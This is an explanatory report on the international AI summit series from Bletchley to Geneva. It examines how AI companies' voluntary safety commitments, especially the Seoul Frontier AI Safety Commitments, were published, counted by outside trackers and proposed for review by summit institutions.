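# The push for AI summits to follow up on companies' safety commitments, from Bletchley to Geneva

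## What companies published for Bletchley and promised at Seoul

Governments take turns hosting the AI summits, a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and the Geneva summit is due on 21 and 22 June 2027. Ministers and heads of government attend, along with company executives, academics and civil society groups. The early summits focused on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available.

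A small number of private companies build those models, so at the first two summits governments sought written undertakings from them as well as declarations from states. The companies published safety policies before Bletchley and signed a list of commitments at Seoul. Both were voluntary, and the summit series had no standing body to check them. Any later check would depend on the wording of the undertakings and on what the next host chose to do.

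### The request before Bletchley

Britain opened formal talks with other countries and AI companies on 4 September 2023 and published five objectives for its summit. The third, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), was to identify measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer. That month Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, asked leading companies to set out their safety policies. Their answers appeared on 27 October, five days before the summit opened.

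Early accounts counted six companies that answered, and later ones counted seven. The UK government's press release of the day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023), named Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023) also gave the number as six. The seventh was Inflection, a start-up building a personal AI assistant. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the web page that collects the answers, lists it, and ministers used the figure of seven from then on.

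The request covered nine areas. Many leading companies had already made promises on six of them in July 2023:

- testing models for dangerous abilities, including by "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weak points
- sharing information about models with governments and users
- security, especially for model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model
- a channel through which outsiders can report vulnerabilities
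- ways to identify AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI

The government suggested two more, monitoring misuse and controlling training data. The ninth area, responsible capability scaling, had the most influence on what came later.

Responsible capability scaling means deciding in advance how to react as models become more capable. A company working this way assesses the risks of a model before developing and deploying it, and keeps watching afterwards. It fixes thresholds ahead of time, meaning levels of risk that it will not accept, such as a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks. For each threshold it commits to particular safeguards, then works out how much risk remains once they are in place. If a model reaches a threshold and the safeguards are not ready, the company pauses development or deployment. In a companion paper, also called *Emerging processes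 for frontier AI safety* (2023), the UK government added that companies should share details of the process with public authorities and accept outside verification, for instance through independent audits. Its advice on thresholds was demanding. Companies should define them so precisely that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had crossed one. (Officials conceded in the same passage that the science of testing was too young for predefined tests to catch every risk.)

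Answers written to that specification would have given an outsider something to check a year later, but the government did not ask for them in that form. It wrote that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", called the paper a potential menu, and left each company to decide which items applied to it, so the companies had no common standard to meet. The government published no grades with the answers and set no date for a second round. On follow-up, the press release said only that the UK's new AI Safety Institute, a state body for testing advanced models, could take the "conversation about safety policies" forward in its research.

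Outside researchers graded the companies' policies instead. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023) treated the government's menu as a checklist of 42 practices. Fifteen reviewers gave each company two points for a practice its policy clearly met, one for a practice it might have met and none for a practice it failed to meet. Anthropic came first with 82% of the available points. Google DeepMind and Microsoft scored 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%; the reviewers did not cover Inflection. Only Anthropic had published a policy on responsible capability scaling. Google DeepMind was still preparing one, OpenAI had announced one without releasing it, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's unfinished document.

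It is easy to read too much into these percentages. They are shares of points, and a "maybe" earned half marks, so Anthropic's 82% could in principle come from as few as 27 practices clearly met out of 42. The reviewers also scored what companies had written rather than what they did. And every company met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers took as a hint that the government had worded it too loosely. Still, a small group with a spreadsheet was able to compare six companies side by side, and quickly, because it had a list of practices to compare them against. Expertise was evidently available, but the group had no official standing, and the companies had no reason to come back with better answers.

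At the summit itself, participants did little more than discuss the policies. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), they urged all frontier developers to develop and publish such policies further. Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing, and the participants agreed to return to this and other "more ambitious policies" at the summits in Korea and France. A week later, ministers said in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that companies had formalised their positions so that the public could scrutinise them.

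### The commitments signed at Seoul

Six months later, the companies signed a common text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the "Seoul commitments" from here on), which the British and Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) named 16 signatories. They included all seven companies from the Bletchley exercise: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine were Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more companies joined later, and the UK government added them to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began. MLex (2025), a regulatory news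 service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai.

The full text, as archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has three outcomes and eight numbered paragraphs. The central duty comes before them. Companies undertake to publish, by the French summit, "a safety framework focused on severe risks" that shows how they have met the commitments. A safety framework here is a company's published account of how it will assess severe risks, which risks it would find intolerable and what it would do about them.

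The first outcome is about managing risk. Companies promise to assess risks across a model's whole life (paragraph I). They also promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose them, give specific examples and monitor how close their models come (II). They are to describe how they will keep risks within those limits (III) and what they will do if a model reaches one (IV), and to keep investing in their ability to do all this (V). The second outcome, accountability, has one paragraph, which covers roles, responsibilities and resources inside the company (VI). The third is transparency towards outsiders (VII and VIII).

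The strongest promise in the text is in paragraph IV, where companies commit that "in the extreme" they will choose "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep its risks below the thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report that Bletchley commissioned, welcomed this in the government's press release as a commitment to halt dangerous models until companies can make them safe. He added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. How much the promise binds companies depends on the thresholds, which they set themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They also judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue. A company may change its approach over time if it publishes the change and its reasons, so on a fair reading it could move a threshold it found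 inconvenient and stay within the commitments.

The transparency paragraphs have similar gaps. Companies promised to report publicly on how they are carrying out paragraphs I to VI, except where doing so would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as their home governments, again as appropriate. Under paragraph VIII, they promised to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public help assess their risks, their frameworks and whether they follow them. A company could satisfy paragraph VIII by reporting that no outsider has a role.

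Seoul was a clear advance on the 2023 request when it came to pausing, which had been one option among several and was now a promise signed by 16 companies. Seoul was weaker on outside checking. The British paper had listed external verification and independent audits among the practices of responsible capability scaling. At Seoul, companies agreed to consider outside evaluations of their *models* where appropriate, but they did not agree to let anyone audit whether they were following their *frameworks*. A closing definition states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but it does not name anyone to do the assessing.

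### A deadline for publication

The Seoul signatories could tie their promise to a French summit because one had been planned since Bletchley. On 1 November 2023 the UK government announced, in *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), that Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would host the next in-person summit a year later. By May 2024 the French summit had moved to early 2025. The commitments refer to the summit but give no date, so postponing it again would have moved the deadline too.

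The companies had promised to publish a document by the time the French summit met. They did not promise to present it there, answer questions about it or report on progress afterwards, and nobody at the summit had a duty to read it. Describing this arrangement as follow-up at the next summit, as people sometimes do, therefore overstates it. Some people expected more than the text required. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection, one of the signatories, said in the press release that the company looked forward to discussing its framework alongside others in France. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

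The governments' Seoul documents do not fill the gap. Ten countries, including France, and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, which is reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In it they "note" the company commitments, a cooler verb than the "welcome" they gave their own statement on safety science, and look forward to meeting again in France. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU set governments the task of working with companies and researchers to identify thresholds for severe risk, aiming to have proposals ready before the French summit in Paris. They also recognised a growing role for themselves in promoting credible external evaluations of models developed in their own countries. The UK government wrote only that governments, academia and the AI community would now prepare for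 France in its closing release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Governments did not use any of these texts to give France, Britain, Korea or the safety institutes the job of judging whether a company had kept its word. (Think tanks have since proposed giving such work to a permanent secretariat or a coordinating group of past, present and future hosts.) The closest candidates are the home governments, which the commitments define as those of the countries where companies have their headquarters. As a home government, France had a claim to confidential detail from only one of the original 16 companies, Mistral AI. France was also already planning a broader summit. Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that safety would be only one of five topics there, according to the center's *The AI Seoul Summit*.

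British MPs raised the problem within two days, in a Commons debate on 23 May 2024 recorded in the UK Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The junior technology minister, Saqib Bhatti, described the deadline and the promise not to deploy. Chris Bryant, for the opposition, asked whether companies were "still marking their own homework" and whether they had kept the commitments they made at Bletchley six months earlier. Bhatti agreed that the agreements were voluntary and defended relying on existing regulators, but did not say in that reply whether companies had kept their Bletchley commitments.

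A publication deadline takes far less work than a standing review, meaning a regular check fixed in advance and not left to each host. Anyone can see online whether a company has posted a framework, and twelve companies had done so by the later count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A standing review needs criteria, a reviewer with access to the company, and a set date for the reviewer to return. It would also have to settle questions that don't arise with a deadline, such as whether a given signatory has a frontier model, since the commitments cover only frontier models.

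Even when companies publish their commitments, a review may not be possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks published after Seoul, found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54%, triple the median of about 18%. The scale is the assessors' own and others might weight it differently, but the finding about vagueness matters whatever the scale. The British advice of 2023 had tried to prevent this problem with its test of whether multiple observers would agree.

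The British government's position had changed little by the summer of 2025, after the Paris deadline had passed. In January it had said that planned binding requirements on the most powerful models would build on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, according to a written answer in the UK Parliament (2025). In July an MP asked what ministers were doing to make the signatories honour their promises. "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements," the minister Feryal Clark replied in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), adding that the AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute) was in discussions with all major developers. Clark was also asked for an assessment of Google and its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The answer, in the UK Parliament's *Google* (2025), did not include one, but repeated the points about expectations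 and discussions and welcomed Google's recently published framework.

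## The Paris deadline of February 2025

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. Eleven weeks before the summit, their staff met researchers and British officials near San Francisco to discuss drafts. This meeting was the closest that any event tied to the summits had yet come to an organised review. The Paris summit itself dealt with other matters.

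### The November 2024 conference

The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) and GovAI held the invitation-only conference on 21 and 22 November 2024. Their first priority was to attract employees working on the commitments at the signatory companies, and their second was to attract researchers in fields such as risk modelling, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. About 100 people attended, and speakers presented 51 papers, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

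AISI's call for submissions, in *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), followed the Seoul text almost paragraph by paragraph. Its questions included who should set thresholds and what information companies should share with the public, with select groups or only with governments. Signatories could also present all or part of their current or draft frameworks and ask for feedback. The UK Government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* (2024) had advertised the event as a chance for companies to "take stock". Dennis, Clifford and colleagues reported for GovAI, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, that companies shared detailed updates on their frameworks at the conference, which they described as an "additional checkpoint" on the commitments.

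So the conference had several parts of a review: a fixed date, an agenda drawn from the commitments, a state body with technical expertise, and companies describing their own work. But it was a workshop. Companies chose what to show, and the organisers had not set out to grade anyone. It also came before the deadline, so it could not establish who had met it. GovAI described the results as debate, "several areas of consensus" and directions for future work, without naming the companies that had shown a framework or the points on which people agreed. (GovAI had also given some of the companies feedback on their frameworks that year. That was useful help, but it would sit awkwardly with a reviewer's job.)

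Some written guidance appeared on 5 February 2025, which left any company still drafting its framework five days to use it before the Paris summit. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) summarised what companies, governments and researchers then thought a good framework should contain, under the headings of risk assessment, risk mitigation and governance.

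### What France put on the agenda

Seoul had involved about 30 governments. France invited about 90 countries and nearly 1,000 participants, according to a January count by Dennis and colleagues, and organised the summit around five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust in AI, a theme that the law firm Akin's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* said was meant to consolidate the mechanisms that build trust, based on an objective scientific consensus about safety and security. Dennis and colleagues still considered safety a core component of the summit. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* said trust was "no longer the central pillar", which seems more accurate given the hosts' stated goals. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) listed three: giving many more people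 access to independent, safe and reliable AI, making AI less harmful to the environment, and making its global governance effective and inclusive.

The French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* explained the wider agenda. President Emmanuel Macron called the future of AI a question of sovereignty and strategic independence. The organisers worried about a market concentrated "in the hands of a few private actors", and pointed to strong demand for AI access and skills from emerging and developing countries. They also cited forecasts that the sector's energy needs would be ten times higher in 2026 than in 2023. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, wrote that the organisers had consulted 800 companies and civil society groups, and that respondents around the world did not want to be passive consumers of AI.

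France also had a commercial motive. Several pages of the press kit promote the country as a place to invest and present Mistral AI as one of its champions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies concluded in *France's AI Action Summit* that Macron wanted to emphasize optimism and opportunity rather than risk management.

Much of the French case is reasonable. A country with no frontier developer may care more about getting access to AI than about how an American company words its risk thresholds. But the hosts could have acted on that case without leaving out the Seoul deadline. A session on the frameworks would have fitted easily under the theme of trust.

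The published programme does not list a session on the companies' safety frameworks. The French Foreign Ministry's outline covers a scientific conference on 6 and 7 February, a cultural weekend, a forum for all participants on 10 February and a plenary of heads of state and government on 11 February, with more than 100 side events. Someone may well have discussed the frameworks at the forum or on the margins, but the signatories of the summit's statement did not mention the frameworks, the deadline or the companies that had failed to publish one. In the full text, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, they commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The leaders at Seoul had used the same verb nine months earlier, before any framework was due.

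In the statement, signatories looked forward to a summit in Kigali, a UNESCO ethics forum in Thailand, the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit as occasions "to follow up on our commitments". Those were mostly new commitments made in Paris, on public interest AI, energy and jobs. The list does not include the next summit in the series, in India, although India co-chaired the Paris meeting.

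A working group at Paris did review existing AI governance initiatives, though these were international and regional initiatives rather than company frameworks. The group, made up of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, spent seven months on AI governance and compiled the review from what the bodies behind the initiatives declared. It then decided not to publish it. The group's co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, explained in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the rapporteurs had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to verify these declarations". Anyone checking the Seoul commitments on behalf of the summit would have faced the same lack of capacity and legitimacy.

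### Who refused to sign

Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. Vice President JD Vance expressed the American position most clearly in his speech to the summit, where he warned that heavy regulation could kill a young industry. He told the audience that his subject was AI's opportunities, not its safety.

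Britain therefore wanted more on security and the United States wanted less regulation, but neither objected that the summit had failed to review the Seoul commitments. Their absence still mattered for any later review, because Britain ran the institute with the most experience of the frameworks, and the United States, as home government of nine of the 16 original signatories, had the widest claim to those companies' confidential details.

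### Six compliant companies, or twelve

There was no official count, so outside groups made their own. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, launched a Seoul Commitment Tracker covering the 16 original signatories. It recorded whether each had a policy for evaluating severe risks in place by 10 February and whether that policy met every component of the Seoul commitment. The project also graded each company on the quality of its policy as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that Anthropic had the best grade, a B-, and that six companies had an F. Ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every component. The project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

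*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reported that the tracker found six companies had met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short. Even the companies that met the commitments scored no higher than a B-.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps an index of published frameworks. It covers all 20 signatories, late joiners included. As of December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* sorted them as follows:

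- **With a framework (12):** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI
- **Without one (6):** 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai
- **Listed apart (2):** IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices

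Ten months after the deadline, at least six signatories had still not published what they promised. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at eight of 20, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures. All three Chinese signatories are among the eight.

The Midas Project's tracker found six compliant companies, while METR found twelve. Late publication explains little of the gap, because METR already counted twelve policies in March 2025, including a draft from xAI. Part of the gap arises because METR's twelve include Magic and Nvidia, late signatories that The Midas Project did not grade. Without them, ten of the original 16 companies had published a framework and six had not. Those numbers match the tracker's results exactly if the six companies it rated fully compliant and the four it rated partially compliant are the ten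 that published. This is an inference, because the ITU does not name the companies in each category, but it suggests that The Midas Project and METR agreed on who had published and differed over what counts as compliance.

Companies' follow-through can be judged by three tests. The easiest is publication, or whether the company has put out a framework for severe risks. The second is coverage, or whether the framework contains everything the company promised at Seoul. The hardest is conduct, or whether the company follows its framework. METR's index records publication, while the tracker's headline count mainly measures coverage. Separating the tests helps distinguish the three companies that The Midas Project named as falling short: Meta had published a framework, xAI a draft and Mistral nothing.

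Coverage also depends on how strictly one reads the policies. In a separate comparison of the twelve policies, METR looked for nine common elements. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updates, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development. Cohere's policy has no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting either development or deployment, although thresholds and the promise to stop are central to the Seoul text. Six policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Midas Project, however, judged that Meta had fallen short. Both findings can be right, because METR recorded whether an element appeared in policies as they stood in late 2025, while The Midas Project judged whether each company had fulfilled a promise by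 February. Coverage can also change, because companies can rewrite their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found even the industry's leaders retreating from earlier commitments.

### Google under the three tests

Google easily passes the publication test. Its AI division, Google DeepMind, has published a Frontier Safety Framework, which had reached version 3.0 by the time of METR's December 2025 comparison.

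Google's framework has all nine of METR's elements, and The Midas Project named Google among the companies that address serious risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. However, in the version published shortly before the Paris deadline, Google presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The Seoul promise to halt in extreme cases has no such condition. Readers could credit Google with covering the point and being candid about its limits, or conclude that it promised less than it had at Seoul.

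Conduct is much harder to judge. Google's framework, for example, commits it to re-evaluating a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026). When Model Republic asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model.

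The framework's trigger is performance, and a near tripling of a model's score on reasoning puzzles is hard to call immaterial, even though it does not show that the model is more dangerous. Google's reply makes sense only if the rule excludes a new mode on an existing model, and the quoted wording doesn't settle whether it does. Model Republic asked what Google had published, but Google could have run evaluations without publishing them, and only someone with access to the company's records could find out.

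An outside reviewer with that access would still need to pin down the wording. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes ways to do this. The reviewer could grade a company directly against the sentences in its framework, but the result would be highly open to interpretation. Alternatively, the company or a firm it hires could first turn each commitment into controls, which are specific procedures that a reviewer can check. For Google's rule, a control might specify which tests count, how large a gain triggers a new evaluation and who must sign off the evaluation before release. The reviewer could then settle the dispute over Deep Think by looking up a record. In February 2026, nobody had the job of doing this. Model Republic, writing about a similar dispute, observed that no independent body exists to resolve such questions before a model is released.

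## What the think tanks proposed, and the case against it

Before the Paris summit opened, researchers at several think tanks had asked who would check the companies' promises. A group connected with GovAI wanted companies to report to each summit. An Oxford-led group designed lasting arrangements for the whole series of summits. Raluca Csernatoni, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wanted summits to lead to binding agreements. The Future Society, a think tank on AI governance, consulted experts who called for a public report card on companies.

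### Companies reporting to each summit

The most direct proposal came from Dennis and colleagues in January 2025. They wanted to make the summit series the "definitive global forum for tracking progress" on the Seoul commitments. Under their plan, more companies would sign, especially Chinese ones, since Zhipu had been the only Chinese signatory at Seoul. Companies would report on their safety frameworks at each summit, and regular public scrutiny would hold them to their commitments. The five authors wrote in their own names, and GovAI states that its blog posts do not represent its views as an organisation.

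The proposal would have involved an audience and a recurring date, but no reviewer, criteria or penalty. Summits would only "allow" companies to give updates. A company with a weak framework could decline, or give a polished talk about it. Even so, the Seoul text had not asked for any presentation, and a company that stayed silent while its rivals reported would have been conspicuous.

Dennis and colleagues thought that locking in the old promises might matter more than strengthening them. Their main reason was that the series is worth little without the United States and China, and neither country's participation was secure. A new administration was about to take office in Washington, and its rhetoric was moving from safety towards national security. China had not joined the Seoul Declaration, although it considers itself a founding member of the summit series, a position it holds in no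 other AI forum outside the United Nations. Demanding too much too quickly could drive participants away, while a later summit might have more political room for ambitious promises. They also worried that new promises would not be credible if nobody acted on the old ones.

That was a sensible ranking for January 2025, but the Seoul commitments are vague in that they let companies set their own thresholds, and locking them in would preserve that vagueness.

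In *The AI Summit Series*, another GovAI post that represents only its author's views, the economist Lucia Velasco argued that as summits take on more themes, declarations and commitments pile up until it becomes hard to keep track of what anyone agreed. Senior officials and executives already have the G7, the G20, the World Economic Forum and several other events to attend, and they can't engage deeply with five workstreams at one summit. She proposed focusing mainly on advanced AI, with an agenda close to the work of the AI safety institutes. A framework covering three to five years would set the goals, and working groups would continue from one summit to the next.

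### The Oxford-led design

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) turned these ideas into a full institutional design. The memo has thirty authors, led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They include three GovAI researchers, two from Carnegie, several Chinese academics and Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit. Two authors work for Google DeepMind, whose promises a review would cover. Under the memo's disclaimer, authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation, so the memo can't be read as the position of GovAI or Carnegie.

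The design divides each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, the memo's term for roughly what others call frontier AI. A core group of governments would belong to it, along with the leading AI companies, which would be observers if only countries could be members. The possible members were the European Union and 15 countries, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. Track 2 would cover AI in the public interest and be open to many more countries. The core group would set the agenda for Track 1, and the host would set it for Track 2.

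Five further arrangements would carry work from one summit to the next:

- A small core team would stay on as a semi-permanent secretariat across several summits, next to staff appointed by each host.
- The previous, current and next hosts would plan together as a troika, an arrangement that the G20 also uses.
- A committee of Track 1 members would keep a multi-year roadmap and update it with expert advice.
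- Ministers and technical experts from the core group would hold interim meetings between annual summits.
- Hosting would rotate between regions. Track 1 countries in the region would bid, and the core group would choose the host two years ahead.

Velasco and colleagues wanted governments to name the next three hosts and start building the secretariat within six months. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) made much of the same case a year and a half later.

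Velasco and colleagues list tracking progress on earlier commitments among the purposes of the interim meetings, and they suggest that a secretariat could track commitments between summits. But the memo's detailed description of an interim meeting does not mention company commitments. In it, participants review technical progress, discuss the latest scientific report and prepare for the main summit.

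The secretariat has a similar weakness. Velasco and colleagues compared three models and described only the strongest, a formal and independent secretariat, as having a "centralized authority to track commitments". They recommended the middle model instead, which they expected to provide "modest institutional memory". They had good reasons, since a formal secretariat needs money and complex negotiations, and countries may distrust the organisation that houses it. China, for example, does not belong to the OECD, which houses the secretariat of a comparable AI partnership. But the model they recommended leaves a secretariat that keeps the list of promises, with nobody authorised to decide whether a company has broken one.

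### Binding agreements and public grades

Carnegie takes no institutional positions on policy, so its proposals come from individual researchers. Four months before the Paris summit, Csernatoni (2024) called for a move from symbolic gestures to enforceable commitments in *The AI Governance Arms Race*. Csernatoni criticized "summit pageantry", meaning high-profile gatherings that mostly yield declarations and voluntary promises. Such promises are useful early on, Csernatoni wrote, but without enforcement companies can choose which ones to follow, so summits should be "launchpads for binding international agreements". By that standard, the Seoul summit had already fallen short, and better tracking of its commitments would not have fixed that.

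Compliance with binding rules also needs to be checked, as one of Csernatoni's own examples illustrates. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is legally binding, but Csernatoni found that it lacks a robust mechanism for reporting on and enforcing compliance.

Later commentary from Carnegie has been more favorable to the summits. Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who attended all four, discussed them with Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India in a podcast, *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar 2026). He called the Seoul commitments a good start but too general. Companies promise to test their models, for instance, but don't specify what a reviewer would need to know before starting work: which tests they will run, how far a third party will be involved, what results they will publish, and to whom they will report serious incidents.

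Carnegie India also published *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays in which Tejas Bharadwaj judged that the leading AI countries have little interest in a global watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Bharadwaj suggested that Switzerland, as the next host, open discussions on an institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, that would independently audit AI models. Such audits would be valuable, but like the outside evaluations in the Seoul text, they would assess models rather than check whether developers follow their frameworks.

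The Future Society and four French organisations ran a public consultation in partnership with the Paris summit, gathering views from 11,661 citizens and more than 200 expert contributors. The Future Society led the expert part, which drew on academics, nonprofits, unions and scientific organisations across five continents. It asked them what they wanted, how to implement proposals and how to coordinate the groups involved. The consultation produced five priorities, covering global governance, safety standards, education, the environment and AI in the public interest. Under safety standards, participants strongly supported an "AI Corporation Commitments Report Card" and clear thresholds for oversight. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank that organised a summit side event with The Future Society, also listed companies' accountability for their commitments among the consultation's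 main concerns.

After the summit, The Future Society compared the results with the recommendations and found that Paris had met 55% of them but lacked a mechanism for holding companies accountable. The recommendations were so broad that a host could do well on education, energy and public interest projects and still do nothing about the Seoul commitments. The Future Society also helped to draw up the recommendations, so its score is best read as a participant's assessment.

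Outside groups can grade companies on their commitments without a summit. The Midas Project graded the Seoul signatories within days of the deadline, with no government involved. After the New Delhi summit, the nonprofit Partnership on AI made a broader pledge in *Building Momentum* to track progress on past and future summit commitments. Summit hosts can't edit what such groups publish, but the groups mostly see what companies choose to disclose, and companies can ignore their questions.

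### Would anyone still want to host?

Velasco and colleagues themselves set out the main political objection to a more permanent structure. Each host has been free to shape its summit around national interests, local industry and the priorities of its leader. That freedom helps to bring in heads of government, whose involvement raises the summit's prestige and gives negotiators the leverage to win commitments from others. If outsiders fix the agenda, leaders may lose interest. (They add a caveat: the early successes may owe as much to particularly determined leaders in Britain and France as to the flexible format.)

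Their answer is the two tracks, since the host keeps control of Track 2. Reviewing old promises would also take little time, perhaps an afternoon of an event that lasts several days.

A host would probably worry about embarrassing a company it is promoting, though, rather than about time. An official review in Paris would have shown that Mistral AI, the company France was promoting, had missed the deadline. Other hosts with a company to promote would also be tempted to avoid the subject. A second track would not remove that temptation, but holding the review at an interim meeting in another country might.

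The host's freedom to set the agenda also has a better justification than prestige. In the Carnegie India collection, Singh argued that India, by shaping its own agenda, had shown that frontier developers need not define the global conversation on AI. Cuéllar made a related point on the podcast: a conversation about risks can't be global unless participants take seriously what people in different places hope to gain from the technology. Both arguments justify giving other subjects plenty of room, but not dropping the question of whether companies kept their earlier promises.

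### A small group of powerful members

The proposed core group would leave out most of the world. No African or Latin American country is on the memo's list of possible Track 1 members. Only Track 1 countries could bid to host, so Africa would have no eligible bidder if its turn came, and Switzerland could not have bid for the Geneva summit. The list was only illustrative, and members would review the criteria periodically, but it suggests that a test of AI capability would leave few countries eligible.

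Velasco and colleagues accept that a select group would lose some legitimacy, but argue that smaller groups reach concrete agreements more easily and that countries with fewer resources already take part in broader AI discussions, including at the United Nations. As another remedy, Dennis and colleagues proposed that a leading AI state and a second country co-host each summit.

The companies' place in the core group is harder to defend. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that critics of the New Delhi summit complained of corporate capture and the physical exclusion of civil society. Under the Oxford-led design, AI companies would take part in the track that monitors their own promises, while many civil society groups would probably be in the other track. In an earlier post, Velasco suggested giving different kinds of participants equal representation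 on planning committees and working groups, which would help.

However, keeping the series informal does not make it more inclusive. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* said civil society has to react to each summit as it comes because the series has no secretariat, no open process for choosing hosts and no multi-year agenda. Large companies can do that more easily than small nonprofits.

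Excluding a country from a review also matters less than excluding it from a negotiation. An excluded country has no say in an agreement, but it can still read a published list of which companies kept their promises. The case for publishing the results is therefore strongest for the countries that Track 1 would leave out.

### Reviewing without enforcing

A company could carry on as before even if a reviewer found that it had broken its commitments. Singh put a similar criticism to Cuéllar: nobody enforces the declarations, companies can walk away from voluntary commitments, and the summits are essentially photo opportunities. Cuéllar replied that international progress usually looks messy to the people involved. The world cut its nuclear weapons from about 70,000 to about 12,000 and limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and both took many meetings that seemed to accomplish little.

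These examples support meeting repeatedly, but they are weak support for voluntary promises. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals is a binding treaty, and treaties also drove much of the reduction in nuclear weapons. Csernatoni could use the same history to argue for binding agreements.

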